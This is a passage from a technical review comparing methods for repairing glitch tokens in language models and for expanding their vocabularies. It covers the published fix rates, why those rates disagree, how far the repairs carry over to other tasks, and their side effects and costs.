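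Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, describe a much larger case. The company Liquid AI nearly doubled the vocabulary of a model with 8.3 billion parameters, mainly to serve languages such as Hindi and Thai. It started the 61,866 new rows at the average of their pieces and then trained in two stages:

| Stage | What changes | Training text |
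|---|---|---|
| 1 | New rows only | 600 billion tokens, mostly in languages that needed the new entries |
| 2 | Whole model | 400 billion tokens, balanced across languages |

Changing the vocabulary had lowered the model's average benchmark score by 5.8 points. The first stage recovered 4.8 points, and the second returned the model to at least its former level overall.

An attempt to train everything at once damaged parts of the model that already worked. Smith and colleagues also found that the old embedding rows drifted harmfully if they were trained while the rest of the model was frozen. Similarly, Dobler and colleagues found that training all the rows led to fewer correct definitions than training only the new ones.

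Freezing the old rows protects existing behaviour. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026), which added Nepali tokens to a model, notes that when the input contains no new tokens, every old token gets the same score as before. The probabilities still change slightly because the new tokens also receive a share. Retraining only the input row of an existing rare token, in a model with separate input and output tables, avoids even this change.

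When Smith and colleagues used mostly English text in the second stage, the model's scores on multiple-choice tests held up, but it became worse at a wide range of tasks that required it to write. Multiple-choice tests alone could therefore miss the damage.

A trillion tokens is far more than a developer would need to repair a few hundred entries. A smaller experiment by Dobler and colleagues better illustrates how initialisation and further training work together. They added 1,000 Arabic tokens to Mistral 7B, using 100 snippets per token for distillation, and then trained the embeddings and the first and last layers. With its original tokens, the model scored 47.4% on Arabic multiple-choice tests. With distilled rows, it scored 44.2% before the extra training and 47.5% afterwards. With rows that started as simple averages, it went from 36.2% to 45.4%, so further training made up for most,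 but not all, of the weaker initialisation.

### Why the published fix rates disagree

The three papers that compare repairs report quite different results for the same methods:

| Method | *GlitchProber* paper | GlitchCleaner paper | GlitchPatch paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 50.06% | 50.08% | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | – | – | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | – | 86.88% | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | – | – | 85.10% |

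The first two figures for GlitchProber agree because Fan and colleagues took their percentages from the original paper. They found fewer glitch tokens, and the numbers of repaired tokens in their table match the old percentages applied to the new totals. For Llama 2, for example, 62.58% of 4,743 is 2,968. Only Tang and colleagues measured GlitchProber's repair rate again.

Tang and colleagues used ten mostly newer models, but this explains only part of the gap between their repair rates and those in the original papers. GlitchProber repaired 37.60% of the glitch tokens in Mistral 7B Instruct version 0.1 in its own paper, and 20.96% in version 0.2 in the GlitchPatch paper. For GlitchCleaner on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Fan and colleagues report a repair rate of 95.09%, while Tang and colleagues report 68.07%.

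The choice of tasks does not seem to explain the different results. Fan and colleagues tested mainly repetition, while Tang and colleagues also required correct spelling and length. But when Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that failed the repetition task, the average for GlitchCleaner fell slightly, to 68.3%. Tang and colleagues also tested the whole vocabulary, including the partial UTF-8 tokens that Fan and colleagues had filtered out.

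The wording of the prompts probably matters more. An adapter trained on one question should do best on that question and may do worse when it has to handle several tasks. The two versions of GlitchCleaner may also differ. Fan and colleagues describe a switch that should always leave the model's original answer unchanged when a prompt contains no listed token. Yet Tang and colleagues report that their version broke 713 working tokens, which suggests that their switch worked differently.

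Each paper ranks its own method first. The *GlitchProber* paper compares its method only with a simplified version of the same method. The GlitchPatch test is the most useful comparison, because it applied the same criteria to all four methods on the same tokens, and the methods ranked in the same order in all ten models. But its designers also developed two of the four methods, including the winner. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps, and an independent test would be valuable.

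### Does the model understand a repaired token?

A model that has learned to repeat a string may still not know what it means. Tang and colleagues' three practical tasks give some indication of how far each repair carries over to other uses. The table shows average accuracy for 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models:

| Task | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
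| Answer a question about an entity | 43.7% | 45.2% | 51.4% | 58.4% |
| Copy a sentence | 39.5% | 41.3% | 47.0% | 53.8% |
| Use the string as an identifier in code | 52.6% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 61.3% |

Every method helps, but by much less than its fix rate suggests. In these five models, GlitchCleaner repaired about 71% of the glitch tokens as measured by the short tests, but removed only about a quarter of the errors in sentence copying and less than a fifth of those in code. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the glitch token, but many tokens that pass a short test evidently still cause errors in longer text.

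GlitchPatch, which only gives the model different tokens for the same string, did better than GlitchCleaner on all three tasks, averaging 67.8% against 57.9%. When the model already handles a string's pieces well, using those pieces seems to work better than correcting the faulty token inside the model.

The entity questions are weak evidence of understanding, because answers only had to be relevant, and a model might give a relevant answer just by recognising the name. Dobler and colleagues' definition test is more demanding, but it used common medical words that the models could nearly always define from their pieces. Nobody appears to have trained a model on varied text about its glitch tokens and then asked it for facts it did not know before.

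### Side effects and cost

Tang and colleagues also measured what each repair did to the rest of the model. The figures are averages over ten models, except for the accuracy on neighbouring words, which covers three:

| | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tokens broken | 0.024% | 0.012% | 0.046% |
| Accuracy on questions about neighbouring words | −0.7 points | −0.3 points | −0.5 points |
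| Preparation on eight A100 processors | 2.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 10.4 hours |
| Increase in response time | 9.2% | None | 1.0% |

These effects are small. On three representative models, the average score on four general benchmarks fell by at most 0.18 points. Repair also lowered the rate of unsafe replies to inputs containing glitch tokens.

Fan and colleagues found larger side effects for GlitchProber. Its correction reduced Yi 6B's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 40.71% to 11.22%. Their simple implementation of GlitchProber also slowed Llama 2 from 66.3 tokens per second to 11.8, while GlitchCleaner slowed it to 62.8. Tang and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 9.2% for GlitchProber, so a faster implementation is clearly possible.

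Fan and colleagues call their method lossless, and its average scores hardly changed, but individual scores moved in both directions. Gemma 2B's GSM8K score fell from 10.99% to 9.33%, and its MMLU score rose from 38.14% to 40.27%. Gemma's list has 29,831 glitch tokens, so many ordinary questions probably contain at least one. The adapter then affects how the model processes the whole question, including the words it already handled well. A shorter list, limited to tokens that fail a stricter test, would leave more inputs unaffected.
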